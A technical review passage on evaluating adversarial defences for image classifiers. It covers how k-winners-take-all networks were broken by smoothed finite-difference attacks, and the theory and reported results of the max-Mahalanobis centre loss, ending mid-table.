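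Their other transfer results suggest a different reading. Examples crafted on an ordinary ReLU network reduced the same k-WTA target's accuracy to 61.2%, so they worked better than examples from a nearly identical k-WTA network. They concluded that the two kinds of network have largely separate adversarial examples. But PGD may produce poor examples when it follows a k-WTA network's gradients. If so, transferring examples from a second k-WTA network is a weak test of the first.

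They did not run any attack that queries the target for its scores or labels. In their appendix, they mention the Boundary Attack and similar methods but dismiss them as less effective than white-box gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the two CIFAR-10 networks with $\gamma=0.1$, reducing accuracy to 0% for the one trained ordinarily and 0.16% for the one trained adversarially.

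## Attacking k-winners-take-all networks

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the two released CIFAR-10 networks, both ResNet-18s with $\gamma=0.1$, under the original threat model, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They describe their steps in order, from doubts about the published results to an attack that reduced the networks' accuracy to almost zero.

### Warning signs in the original evaluation

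Tramèr and colleagues were most worried by the lack of score-based and decision-based attacks, which don't depend on the gradients that k-WTA was designed to spoil. Xiao and colleagues had relied on transfer attacks instead. These work well only when the substitute closely resembles the target, and two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can differ greatly internally. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less, and about 50% was claimed for the adversarially trained k-WTA network.

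The gradient attacks also had problems. They ran for only 20 to 40 steps, which may have been too few to converge, and nobody repeated them from new starting points, which often lowers accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Two of them, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, are designed to find perturbations with a small $\ell_2$ norm, so they should have done much worse than PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. They often came within a few percentage points of it, which suggests that PGD was performing poorly.

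The paper also had no plot of accuracy against perturbation budget. Such a plot is an easy check for gradient masking, because a working attack must reduce accuracy to chance or below once the budget is large enough to erase the image.

### What PGD runs into

Tramèr and colleagues first ran plain PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated strongly throughout, and the attack made no reliable progress on its average. It found adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance. They began to suspect that k-WTA might be worse than ReLU, because some of these large swings in the logits could create adversarial examples close to images that an ordinary network would classify correctly and confidently.

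They then moved away from a clean image in one random direction and recorded the true class's logit minus the next highest. The difference alternated between roughly constant plateaus and sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input, while the budget allows about 3%. A single step of the original PGD attack changed each colour value by 0.003, or 0.3%, three times the whole range measured. The gradient describes only the current plateau, and one step goes well beyond it.

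An attack that moves like this can also reach an adversarial example and then leave it. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, shows this on five images with an adversarially trained k-WTA network. A 100-step PGD attack fooled the network on none of them. A second implementation, which returned the best point it had visited instead of the last, fooled it on two. Five images are too few to estimate accuracy, but every evaluation should keep the best point, since doing so takes no extra attack steps.

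### Why differences work where gradients fail

Tramèr and colleagues give a simple case in which gradient attacks are weaker than black-box ones. Rounding an undefended network's logits to a very fine grid makes the gradient zero or undefined everywhere, so PGD fails, but the network is as easy to fool as before. A black-box attacker can still tell which way the logits move by comparing the outputs at two separate points.

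The one-dimensional version is a staircase,

$$\ell(x)=h\lfloor x/h\rfloor ,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. The function rises by $h$ at every multiple of $h$, so over long distances its slope is 1, yet its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Now compare the values at a distance $s$ on either side of $x$:

$$D_s(x)=\frac{\ell(x+s)-\ell(x-s)}{2s}.$$

Rounding down to a multiple of $h$ lowers a number by less than $h$. The numerator therefore differs from $2s$ by less than $h$, and

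$$|D_s(x)-1|<\frac{h}{2s}.$$

The wider the interval, the closer the estimate comes to the true slope. With steps of $h=0.001$, the results are:

| Method | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 |
| Difference with $s=0.0001$ | 0 at four points in five, 5 at the rest |
| Difference with $s=0.0007$ | 0.71 or 1.43 |
| Difference with $s=8/255$ | 0.99 or 1.00 |

A gradient can also be misleading. The function $1.5\,h\lfloor x/h\rfloor-0.5\,x$ has the same overall slope of 1, but its derivative between jumps is −0.5. An attacker who follows that derivative to increase the loss moves in the wrong direction at every point.

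### The gradient of a smoothed loss

An image has thousands of dimensions, so the attacker needs a direction as well as a slope. Averaging the loss over random noise around the image provides one. Let $\delta$ be normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value, and define the smoothed loss

$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_\delta[L(x+\delta)]=\int L(z)\,p_\sigma(z-x)\,dz,$$

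where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. Moving $x$ shifts the density and leaves $L(z)$ alone, so the derivative applies only to $p_\sigma$, which is smooth. Since $\nabla_x\,p_\sigma(z-x)=p_\sigma(z-x)\,(z-x)/\sigma^2$,

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_\delta[\delta\,L(x+\delta)].$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $L$, so the formula holds however many jumps the network has. Using each noise vector together with its opposite reduces the random error and gives the estimate

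$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]$$

from $M$ evaluations of the loss. Each random direction counts in proportion to how much the loss rises along it. The method is known as natural evolution strategies, or NES, and is a close relative of SPSA.

The formula in the full version of the attack paper is different: its brackets contain the sum of two gradients, $\nabla L(x+\delta)+\nabla L(x-\delta)$, instead of a difference of two losses. This is almost certainly a mistake. The surrounding text describes a black-box attack that queries the network, and in the conference version Tramèr and colleagues write that they estimated smoothed gradients "via finite-differences". The printed formula also divides by $\sigma$, which makes sense for differences but not for an average of gradients. SecML-Torch's reimplementation of the attack also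 uses finite differences and no white-box gradients.

The two estimators behave very differently on a function with jumps. For a one-dimensional loss that jumps by $J_k$ at position $t_k$,

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb E[L(x+\delta)]=\mathbb E[L'(x+\delta)]+\sum_k J_k\,p_\sigma(t_k-x).$$

Averaging gradients gives only the first term. On the staircase, that term is zero however many samples are used, and the whole slope comes from the second term. Expectation over Transformation, the standard attack on randomised defences, averages gradients, but using the average of the gradients as the gradient of the average is valid only if the function has no jumps.

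### The attack and its cost

With the difference estimator, the attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 noise vectors with a standard deviation of 8/255 and pair each with its opposite.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss at all 20,000 noisy copies of the current image.
3. Combine the losses into the estimate $\hat g$.
4. Take a PGD step along $\hat g$ and pull the image back into the budget.
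5. Repeat for 100 steps.

The noise is as large as the budget, so the estimate describes the loss over roughly the distance the attacker may move the image. About a third of the colour values in each noisy copy fall outside the budget. This is allowed because the attacker only uses the copies to measure the loss, and only the final submitted image has to stay within the budget.

The dimension of the image explains the large number of samples. Suppose that the loss were exactly linear in the sampled region, with $d$ input values. The estimate from $n$ pairs would then form an angle with the true gradient whose cosine is about

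$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d+1)/n}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d=3{,}072$, this gives 0.18 with 100 pairs, 0.50 with 1,000 and 0.87 with 10,000. The jumps in a real k-WTA network add more noise.

The full attack makes 20,000 evaluations in each of 100 steps, or two million per image, compared with 40 forward and 40 backward passes for the original PGD attack. Training the network takes about 4.5 million forward and backward passes (50,000 images for 90 epochs). If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward one, attacking seven images takes about as much compute as training the network once. The 20,000 evaluations within a step can run in parallel, and the attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, but testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could still take up to 20 billion evaluations. An evaluator would normally run attacks that need less compute first and use this one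 on the images where they fail.

### What the attack left

Accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% for the k-WTA network with ordinary training, the same as for an ordinary ReLU network. For the adversarially trained k-WTA network it fell from about 50% to 0.16%, so adversarial training lost nearly all of its benefit. Xiao and colleagues had measured 43.6% for the adversarially trained ReLU version, and similar accuracy has held up under stronger tests. AutoAttack leaves 44.04% on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

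The likely cause is the attack used during training, which runs into the same plateaus and jumps as any other gradient attack. The network then trains on whatever points that attack reaches instead of on the worst perturbations.

The attack also contradicts the defence's first premise, that gradient attacks are the strongest. It uses only the network's outputs, so anyone who could see the class probabilities and make two million queries could run it without knowing the weights.

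### AutoAttack, component by component

The AutoAttack paper evaluates a k-WTA network, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack's four attacks varied widely in effectiveness against it at a budget of 0.031. In the table, APGD is the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and DLR is the loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled.

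| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 39.99% |
| APGD, DLR loss, targeted | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples. It uses the gradients of the logits to estimate where the nearest decision boundary lies and then moves there, but on a k-WTA network that estimate stops being valid once the input crosses a discontinuity. The untargeted DLR version of APGD, which is not part of AutoAttack, reduced accuracy to 31.27% with five restarts. It did slightly better than the targeted version, which won on every other CIFAR-10 network in the comparison. Because the k-WTA network's gradients carry little information about any class, targeting a particular one gives an attacker little advantage.

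Square Attack did best by a wide margin against the k-winners-take-all network, and that result alone points to gradient masking. On the adversarially trained ReLU network of Mądry and colleagues, the targeted DLR attack is stronger, as is usual, leaving 44.28% accuracy against Square Attack's 53.10%. Square Attack compares the loss at points a finite distance apart, so it can handle jumps in the loss as easily as smooth changes.

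The developers also compared three fixed step sizes for PGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The largest step, twice the perturbation budget, was the least effective on most networks but the most effective on the k-WTA network, where it reduced accuracy under attack to 34.19%, compared with 36.32% for the smallest step. They suggest that PGD with such long steps acts as an informed random search, which suits networks whose gradients are unhelpful.

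AutoAttack left accuracy near 19% because three of its four attacks need gradients and the fourth, Square Attack, ran once with few queries. When the developers gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. That is still at most 100,000 evaluations per image, a twentieth of what the smoothing attack used. A fixed ensemble has to keep computation reasonable on every network, and k-WTA increases the computation needed to find adversarial examples.

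### Letting a search choose the attack

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that assembles an attack for each defence. It searches over attack algorithms, their settings, loss functions and changes to the network, and keeps a sequence of up to three attacks that work well together. The tool was tested on several k-WTA networks, including the adversarially trained one whose accuracy under attack had fallen to 0.16%. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 5.40%, so the gap on the same network is much smaller than the often-quoted one between 19% and 0.16%, which compares two different architectures.

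Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search for this network to see whether the tool could find another effective attack. According to their appendix, it chose three runs of Square Attack, an existing random search method, each with a different loss. These reduced the network's accuracy under attack to 2.31%, removing nearly all the claimed robustness.

Another of their tests shows how much the time limit matters. It used an adversarially trained k-WTA network and half the usual budget, 4/255.

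| Attack at a budget of 4/255 | Accuracy left | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 64.91% | 157 minutes |
| Search, up to 1 second per image and attack | 63.56% | 100 minutes |
| Search, up to 30 seconds per image | 17.70% | 38 hours |

Someone who ran only the first two attacks would have seen two independent tools agree on about 64%. The third run used NES, which had been too slow for the one-second limit. When Yao and colleagues ran four faster attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner) on this network with their libraries' default settings, FGSM did best. That was a warning sign, because a one-step attack should not beat a well-tuned iterative one, and when it does, the iterative attack is usually failing.

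The tool also performed less consistently on the k-WTA networks than on most others. The researchers left the k-WTA network out of a test of how well the search scales because its results varied by about 1.5 percentage points between runs. A single run of an attack that depends partly on chance is therefore a poor basis for a claim.

### Transfer attacks with a better substitute

A transfer attacker can improve on a separately trained copy by training the substitute to imitate the defended network. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested this approach on nine defences, including k-WTA. Their adaptive attacker replaces the true labels of the training images with the defended network's predictions, then trains a substitute on the relabelled images. They varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100%, and compared each defence with an undefended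 network under the same attacks. Seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25%.

This is a stronger test than the transfer attacks in the k-WTA paper, because the substitute is trained on the target's own decisions. It also avoids the jumps, because the attacker can choose a substitute with ordinary activations. But a substitute that matches the target on training images may have different decision boundaries near those images, so these attacks cannot give a tight upper bound.

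Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that only query the target, partly because a form of gradient masking can neutralise the score-based ones. For instance, a network may round its scores so coarsely that small changes in the image don't alter them. The k-WTA activation has no such effect on the scores, and the attack that broke it was score-based. A study limited to transfer attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

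### Could a smooth substitute work?

The smoothing attack considerably weakens Xiao and colleagues' argument that attackers could not use a smooth approximation to get around k-WTA. The smoothed loss $L_\sigma$ is a smooth approximation of the whole network's loss instead of each activation, and it was accurate enough to guide PGD to an adversarial example for almost every image. Tramèr and colleagues looked for just such a smooth version of the decision surface, on which gradient descent could succeed. An attacker only needs to know which direction raises the loss on average and doesn't have to predict which units will win in each layer.

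A narrower version of the claim may still be true, namely that no smooth replacement for the activation itself gives useful gradients by backpropagation. Tramèr and colleagues leave this question as an exercise for the reader, and it appears to be still open. The answer matters in practice because a working substitute would replace 20,000 evaluations per step with one forward and one backward pass.

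A natural candidate replaces the hard cut-off with a gradual one. Let $t$ be the midpoint between the smallest winner and the largest loser, and on the backward pass only, use

$$\tilde\varphi(y)_j=y_j\,s\!\left(\frac{y_j-t}{\tau}\right),\qquad s(u)=\frac1{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\tau$ sets the width of the transition. Consider again the layer with values (0.9, 0.50, 0.49, −0.2) and $k=2$, feeding a unit with weight +3 on the second entry and −3 on the third. The third entry is a loser, so k-WTA gives it a derivative of zero, although a rise of 0.02 would lower the unit's value by 3.03. With $\tau=0.02$ and $t$ held fixed, the substitute gives a derivative of about −19. This is much smaller than the true average slope of about −150, but it has the right sign. Whether the signs would remain right through all the layers of ResNet-18 is the point that Xiao and colleagues doubted, and only an experiment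 could settle it.

The search by Yao and colleagues offers only weak evidence. Their tool could remove layers or replace them on the backward pass, but they list no such changes for k-WTA. The available replacements were the identity function and small convolutional networks, neither of which resembles a competition across a whole layer.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest another shortcut, crafting adversarial examples on a less sparse copy of the network and transferring them to the original. This also appears to be untested. The copy has smaller jumps, so its gradients should be more useful. Athalye and colleagues had used a similar approach against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly drops activations. The k-WTA training recipe lowers $\gamma$ in small steps, producing a series of less sparse networks with weights similar to those of the final one, and these should make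 good substitutes. An attacker who has only the final weights could try the reverse, raising $\gamma$ a little at a time and briefly retraining after each change.

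## Training with max-Mahalanobis centres and the case for it

An ordinary classifier learns both its features and the final layer that turns them into logits. With the max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, the designer instead picks a fixed point in feature space for each class before training, and the network learns to map every image close to the point for its class. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed this loss and argued that packing the features of each class tightly together would let a network learn robustness from the data it already has, with almost no extra computation during training.

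### Placing the centres

Suppose there are $L$ classes and the feature vector has $d$ dimensions. The centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_L$ all have the same length $C$, and they should point in directions as different as possible:

$$\{\mu_i\}=\arg\min_{\|\mu_i\|_2=C}\ \max_{i\ne j}\ \langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle .$$

For vectors of equal length, a smaller inner product means a larger angle and a larger distance, so this rule pushes the two closest centres as far apart as they can go. A short calculation gives the limit. The squared length of the sum of all centres cannot be negative, so

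$$0\le\Big\|\sum_i\mu_i\Big\|_2^2=LC^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle .$$

The last sum has $L(L-1)$ terms, so their average is at least $-C^2/(L-1)$, and the largest of them cannot be below the average. The best arrangement makes every inner product equal to this value, which gives

$$\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|_2^2=2C^2+\frac{2C^2}{L-1}=\frac{2LC^2}{L-1}\quad\text{for all } i\ne j .$$

Points that are all equally far from one another form a regular simplex. With two classes, the centres are the ends of a line segment. With three, they lie 120° apart on a circle of radius $C$ and form an equilateral triangle. Three rays from the middle of the circle, each halfway between two of the centres, divide the plane into equal wedges, one for each class. Four classes give a regular tetrahedron. A simplex with $L$ corners needs at least $L-1$ dimensions.

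The CIFAR-10 experiments used $L=10$ and $C=10$, so the squared distance between any two centres is 2 × 10 × 100 / 9 = 222.2, and the distance is 14.9. An image whose feature vector is at its centre is therefore 7.45 from the nearest decision boundary in feature space. Adding classes brings the centres only slightly closer together. With 100 classes and the same $C$, they are 14.2 apart.

The following procedure generates the centres, writing $\mu_i(j)$ for the $j$-th coordinate of $\mu_i$:

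1. Set $\mu_1$ to the vector of length 1 along the first axis, and all other centres to zero.
2. Take the next centre, $\mu_i$. For $j=1,\dots,i-1$ in turn, set
$$\mu_i(j)=-\frac{1+(L-1)\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle}{(L-1)\,\mu_j(j)},$$
using the coordinates of $\mu_i$ filled in so far.
3. Set $\mu_i(i)=\sqrt{1-\|\mu_i\|_2^2}$, which brings the length of $\mu_i$ to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining centres, then multiply all of them by $C$.

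Centre $j$ has only zeros after its $j$-th coordinate, so each pass through step 2 fixes one more inner product at $-1/(L-1)$ without changing the earlier ones. For three classes, the procedure gives (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866) before the final scaling. The last centre's $L$-th coordinate in step 3 is always zero, so $L-1$ dimensions are enough.

A closed formula exists too. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, use the same simplex as a fixed final layer for data with very unequal class sizes. Scaled to length $C$, their formula is

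$$(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_L)=C\sqrt{\tfrac{L}{L-1}}\;U\Big(I-\tfrac1L\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $U$ is any matrix with $L$ perpendicular columns of length 1. Put simply, one takes $L$ perpendicular unit vectors, subtracts their mean and rescales. The choice of $U$ only rotates the simplex, so it can be random.

In a simplex, all class centres are equally far apart, so the centre for cats is as far from the centre for dogs as from the centre for lorries. For datasets such as CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five, Pang and colleagues suggest a hierarchical version that would place the centres of related classes closer together, but they did not test it.

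### The loss and the decision rule

Let $g(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$. The MMC loss is half its squared distance from the centre of the true class, and the network predicts the class with the nearest centre:

$$L_{\text{MMC}}(x,y)=\tfrac12\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2,\qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\min_i\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2 .$$

Expanding the squared distance to centre $\mu_i$ gives $\|g(x)\|^2-2\langle g(x),\mu_i\rangle+C^2$. The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the nearest centre is also the one with the largest inner product $\langle g(x),\mu_i\rangle$. At prediction time, the network is therefore an ordinary classifier whose final layer is linear with fixed weights. The decision rule itself gives no protection, so any gain in robustness has to come from the loss's effect on $g$.

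The squared distance penalises outliers heavily. Statisticians often avoid it because a few mislabelled points can dominate the fit. Pang and colleagues wanted that sensitivity, since adversarial examples used in training behave like outliers and should get more attention.

### What each predecessor contributed

The formula comes from face recognition, where Wen, Zhang and colleagues introduced it as the centre loss in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (2016). Their loss is the same half squared distance, but training keeps updating the centres from the features of each batch. On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which all features and centres shrink to zero, so training also needs the softmax cross-entropy loss to keep the classes apart.

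Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, replaced this combination with one statistical model. They treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud, with a mean and a spread that the network learns, and compute the probability of each class from these clouds. Their large-margin Gaussian mixture loss has two parts:

- a cross-entropy term on those probabilities, with a margin. On CIFAR-10, a feature's squared distance to any other mean should exceed 1.3 times the squared distance to its own;
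- a likelihood term, with a weight of 0.1, that pulls features towards the mean of their class. With equal classes and unit spreads, it equals the centre loss plus a constant.

Wan and colleagues' own tests suggested that compact features alone do not make a network robust to adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, with an FGSM budget of 0.3, error rates were 84.9% with softmax cross-entropy, 85.5% with the centre loss added and 81.6% with the Gaussian mixture loss. At a budget of 0.1, adding the centre loss raised the error rate from 24.1% to 43.1%. Wan and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples by their low likelihood under the learned Gaussians, but did not claim to prevent the errors.

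Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, fixed the means at the corners of a simplex and the spreads at 1, and trained with cross-entropy on the resulting class probabilities. The name comes from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of a distribution's spread. With unit spreads it is the ordinary distance. They proved that if two equally common classes really are such clouds, with means a distance $\Delta$ apart, then the expected distance from a random point to the boundary between them is

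$$\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,e^{-\Delta^2/8}+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big[1-2\Phi(-\tfrac\Delta2)\big]\approx\tfrac{\Delta}{2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The simplex makes the smallest $\Delta$ as large as possible, so it is the best arrangement against an attacker who moves the feature vector directly. Real attackers move the image. The paper asserts that robustness in feature space carries over to images, but has no theorem for it.

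The attack results in that paper looked very strong. Under BIM, which is PGD without the random start, the CIFAR-10 network kept 91.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255) and 89.7% at 0.20 (51/255), while the softmax network kept 5.5% and 4.2%. Such a small drop when the budget grows fivefold is a warning sign of gradient masking. The paper's Carlini–Wagner results also suggest masking, because that attack fooled the network on nearly every image with an average distortion of only 2.80 on the 0–255 scale, although 0.67 was enough for the softmax network. A year later, the MMC paper, which involved several of the same researchers, tested this 2018 method under 50-step PGD at 8/255. Accuracy was 9.7% under the untargeted attack and at most 1% under the targeted one.

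The MMC loss keeps the fixed simplex of the 2018 network and drops the softmax from training. Because the centres cannot move, the collapse to zero that was possible with the centre loss cannot happen, and no second term is needed to prevent it.

| Loss | Class centres | Softmax in training | Direct pull towards the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss | Learned | Yes, in a second term | Yes |
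| Gaussian mixture loss | Learned, with spreads | Yes | Yes, with a small weight |
| Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis | Fixed simplex | Yes | No |
| MMC loss | Fixed simplex | No | Yes, the only term |

### From scarce data to dense features

The case for the MMC loss begins with the problem that robust classifiers can need more training data than is available. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many training examples a classifier needs with and without an attacker. In its main model, two classes of $d$-dimensional points scatter widely around opposite centres. One training example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly, but to withstand an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\epsilon$, any learning method needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. At a fixed budget,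 the requirement grows with $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Real networks show a similar gap. In the same paper, an adversarially trained network fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Other researchers responded by adding unlabelled images to the training set. Pang and colleagues wanted to make better use of the existing labelled images. Because the loss influences where the features end up, they hoped to use it to crowd the features together and give each image enough neighbours for robust learning.

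#### What softmax leaves open

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. The loss becomes tiny once the true class's logit is much larger than the others, wherever the feature vector is.

The ten-class simplex shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a feature moves 5 units from its own centre towards a wrong one, a third of the way. The 2018 loss, which applies softmax to the same centres, is then about $10^{-16}$, so training does almost nothing to bring the feature back. The MMC loss is 12.5. If the feature instead moves straight outwards from its own centre, to twice the centre's length, the 2018 loss is even smaller, but the MMC loss is 50.

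Pang and colleagues put this in terms of density. They take the thin shell of feature space in which the loss for class $y$ lies between $c$ and $c+\Delta c$, and divide the number of training features in the shell by its volume:

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{number of training features in the shell}}{\text{volume of the shell}} .$$

Their first theorem covers softmax losses whose logits are squared distances scaled by a different spread for each class. Near a given feature, only the true class and its strongest rival matter much, so the theorem includes only those two. The points of equal loss then form a sphere. For one ordering of the two spreads, the sphere's squared radius grows in proportion to $\log(1/c)$ as the loss $c$ goes to zero, so features with lower loss spread over a larger surface. For the other ordering, the loss cannot reach zero.

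However, the theorem applies only when the spreads are unequal. Ordinary softmax cross-entropy and the 2018 loss have equal spreads, and their surfaces of equal loss are flat. For these two losses, the paper observes only that nothing in the loss controls the density. The Gaussian mixture loss has unequal spreads, but the analysis leaves out its likelihood term, which pulls features together. Softmax features also do not always end up scattered. Yang and colleagues describe neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather at their mean and the class means form a simplex late in training on balanced data.

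#### What the MMC loss adds

Under the MMC loss, the points of equal loss are spheres around the class centre, with radius $\sqrt{2c}$. The second theorem gives the density as

$$\text{density}\ \propto\ \frac{N_k\,p_k(c)}{c^{(d-1)/2}},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$ and $p_k(c)$ is the share of them, per unit of loss, whose loss is near $c$. Lower loss means a smaller sphere, and in many dimensions the volume shrinks very fast. Halving every feature's distance from the centre squeezes the class into $1/2^d$ of the volume. (The exponent should be $(d-2)/2$, because a fixed step in loss is not a fixed step in radius, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

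The formula doesn't prove that the density is high near the centre, because $p_k(c)$ may shrink as well. If the features filled a ball around the centre evenly, $p_k(c)$ would fall just fast enough to cancel the denominator, and the density would be the same throughout the ball. The features concentrate only if training drives the loss down. It does so for most training images, and this evidence makes the conclusion plausible.

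Pang and colleagues also count $N_k$ as an advantage. It averages $N/L$ of the $N$ images, whereas the corresponding number in their softmax formula covers only the images of a class that share the same strongest rival, on average $N/L^2$. For CIFAR-10, that is about 5,000 images instead of 500. Much of this difference comes from how the images are counted, since sorting a class by rival doesn't remove any of its features from the space.

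#### The missing step

No theorem supports the last step, from dense features to robust predictions. The paper introduces this step with the word "intuitively", and its reasoning does not account for what the attacker does.

Let $r=\|g(x)-\mu_y\|$ be the distance of a clean image's feature from its centre. On the ten-class simplex, the feature is at least $7.45-r$ from every boundary, so a perturbation $\delta$ certainly cannot change the label if

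$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2<7.45-r .$$

Training on clean images with the MMC loss makes $r$ small for those images, but it doesn't limit the left-hand side, which is how far a small change to the image moves the feature. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length up to 1.74, so even if $r$ is zero, guaranteeing robustness this way requires the feature to move less than about 4.3 units per unit of $\ell_2$ change in the image.

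For example, suppose each image is a single number, which is 0 or less for class A and 1 or more for class B. The function $g$ has to equal $\mu_A$ up to 0 and $\mu_B$ from 1 onwards, but it can cross from one to the other at 0.5 or between 0 and 0.01. Both versions have zero loss and perfectly dense features, but in the second an attacker can fool the network on an image at 0 with a change of less than 0.01. Increasing the distance between the centres doesn't help either, because multiplying $g$ and all the centres by ten makes every distance in feature space ten times larger and leaves every prediction unchanged.

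Schmidt and colleagues' results don't fill the gap. Their lower bound is on the number of independent examples and holds for every learning algorithm, so where their model applies, moving the features of existing examples closer together cannot reduce the number needed below that bound. They also describe a second model in which the right design removes the need for extra data. In that model, every input value is +1 or −1, and rounding each value to the nearer of the two before classification undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. Dense features don't remove perturbations from the input in this way. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, adding similar thresholds to networks helped on the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

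### The reported results

In the main experiments, Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. To attack the MMC networks, they changed the loss that PGD uses. The untargeted attack pushed the feature vector away from the centre of its own class, and the targeted attack pulled it towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. The untargeted attack can be inefficient, because a feature vector can move away from its own centre without getting closer to another. All attacks in the table had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.

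| Training loss | Clean | Targeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 50 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9% | ≤ 1% | 3.7% | ≤ 1% | 3.6% |
| With centre loss | 92.8% | ≤ 1% | 4.4% | ≤ 1% | 4.3% |
| Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis | 92.4% | ≤ 1% | 16.5% | ≤ 1% | 9.7% |
| Gaussian mixture loss | 92.5% | 37.6% | 19.8% | 8.9% | 4.9% |
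| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 43.5% | 29.2% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| MMC, simplex centres | 92.7% | 48.7% | 36.0% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

Training with the MMC loss barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Under 50-step attacks, the resulting models still classified about a quarter of the images correctly, while models trained with cross-entropy classified almost none correctly. Pang and colleagues also ran attacks of 100 and 200 steps and report that accuracy had levelled off by 50. But Tramèr and colleagues later reduced it to below 0.5% with nearly the same perturbation budget.

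The network with random centres tests what the simplex contributes. Its centres have the same length but random directions, so some pairs are closer together. With 64 feature dimensions, for instance, the closest two of ten random centres would typically be about 12 apart instead of 14.9. This network did somewhat worse than the one with simplex centres but clearly better than the 2018 network, which has the best possible centres but no direct pull towards them. Pang and colleagues conclude that density alone brings most of the benefit. But the ranking would be the same if denser features merely made PGD fail more often.

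The MMC network looked less robust against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation. The untargeted attack's perturbations had an average length of 0.17 against the MMC network, compared with 0.07 against the cross-entropy network and at least 0.63 against the adversarially trained networks. A perturbation of length 0.17 fits within the 8/255 budget if it is spread evenly over 30 of the 3,072 colour values. This suggests that PGD missed many adversarial perturbations within that budget, though it doesn't prove that the ones Carlini–Wagner found stayed within it.

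Like k-WTA, the MMC loss also improved tolerance of random noise. When Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 was added to the test images, the MMC network was 69.3% accurate, compared with 52.0% for the cross-entropy network. Adversarial training with cross-entropy did better, reaching 78.9% or 82.2% depending on the attack used in training.

#### Combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training supplies the step that the density argument lacks. If training applies the MMC loss to both an image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, it pulls both features towards the same point, and

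$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2\le 2\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2+2\|g(x')-\mu_y\|_2^2 .$$

A low loss on both therefore limits how far the attack can move the feature, at least for the perturbations the training attack finds. Pang and colleagues tried this with 10-step PGD at 8/255, in one targeted and one untargeted version. The table gives accuracy under the 50-step attacks.

| Training attack | Loss | Clean | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
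|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 31.2% | 16.0% |
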